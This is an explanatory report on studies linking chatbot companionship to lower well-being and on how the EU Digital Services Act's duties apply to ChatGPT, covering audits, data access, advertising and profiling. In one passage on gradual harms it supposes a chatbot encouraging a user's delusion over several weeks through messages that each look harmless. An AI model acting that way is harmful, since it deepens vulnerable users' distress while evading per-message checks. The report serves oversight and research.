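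In a survey of existing chatbot users, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. But heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being. A study that measured only total time could therefore miss the lower well-being among people who use chatbots for companionship.

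Unhappy people may be more likely to seek a chatbot companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) partly addresses this by following users over time on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters. It found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, and that less contact with other people accounted for the link. However, the first survey asked users to pick one main purpose for using the service, while the second asked them to rate each of four purposes, so some apparent changes in use could come from the new question. Something else, such as moving to a new city, could both reduce a person's human contact and lead them to a chatbot.

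Both the developers' research and the independent studies found that people who rely on chatbots most tend to be worse off, and neither trial found a large average effect over a few weeks. Heavy use in general, however, was associated with worse outcomes in the OpenAI trial but higher well-being in the 2025 survey. The trial gave everyone a daily conversation to complete, whereas survey respondents may have used chatbots heavily for work or study, so the extra time probably reflected different kinds of use in the two groups.

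Randomising individuals should work better for chatbots than for social networks, because one person's chats rarely appear on another person's screen. One person's chatbot use could still affect another person's outcomes, for example if a teenager's friends start confiding in chatbots instead of in her. But a developer could learn a lot by keeping a random group of users on a less agreeable version for a year, then surveying everyone, including people who had stopped using the product.

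### What the EU will require of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, the first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the 45 million threshold for designation (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026, *Between search and platform*).

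OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors and mental well-being, undergo yearly audits and give vetted researchers access to data. It must also publish an archive of its adverts and offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling.

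It is unclear how far these duties extend to conversation. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", but the legal category covers search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites an example from Politico in which a request for the names of election candidates should fall under the DSA, while a discussion about whom to vote for may not. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, so a narrow reading of the category could leave out more than half of them.

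The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ChatGPT's chat function could be one such system. OpenAI would then have to assess emotional reliance as a risk to mental well-being. If the chat function were excluded, the company could assess how ChatGPT selects sources on depression and ignore a three-hour conversation with a depressed user.

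Even under the broad reading, several duties are poorly suited to private conversations. Researchers' right to publicly accessible data is of little use when the chats are private. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the rule on profiling has a similar weakness. A user can switch off ChatGPT's memory of past sessions, but may still reveal an illness, a political opinion or a low mood within one session, which the chatbot will use to shape later answers.

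Advertising raises the same difficulty. In August OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in 31 markets, matching them to the topic of the conversation. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing conversations where their products may be relevant. Publishing the hints would show whether a company had asked to appear beside, say, discussions of health symptoms. But the DSA requires disclosure of the groups of people an advert targets, and Olaizola Rosenblat expects OpenAI to argue that a topic is not such a group.

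Harms that build up gradually are the hardest to measure. A chatbot might encourage a delusion over several weeks through messages that each look harmless, so a count of rule-breaking messages would miss much of the harm. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations in which its safeguards need strengthening, and the company has since worked on detecting risks that become clear only over time.

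Vetted researchers could request the error rates behind OpenAI's October estimates, or the results of its A/B tests on more and less agreeable models, without reading anyone's chats. Auditors could have clinicians review a small sample of flagged and unflagged conversations in a secure environment, which would show how often the software was wrong. If OpenAI repeated its estimates each year with the same definitions, regulators could tell whether the share of users in difficulty was rising or falling.
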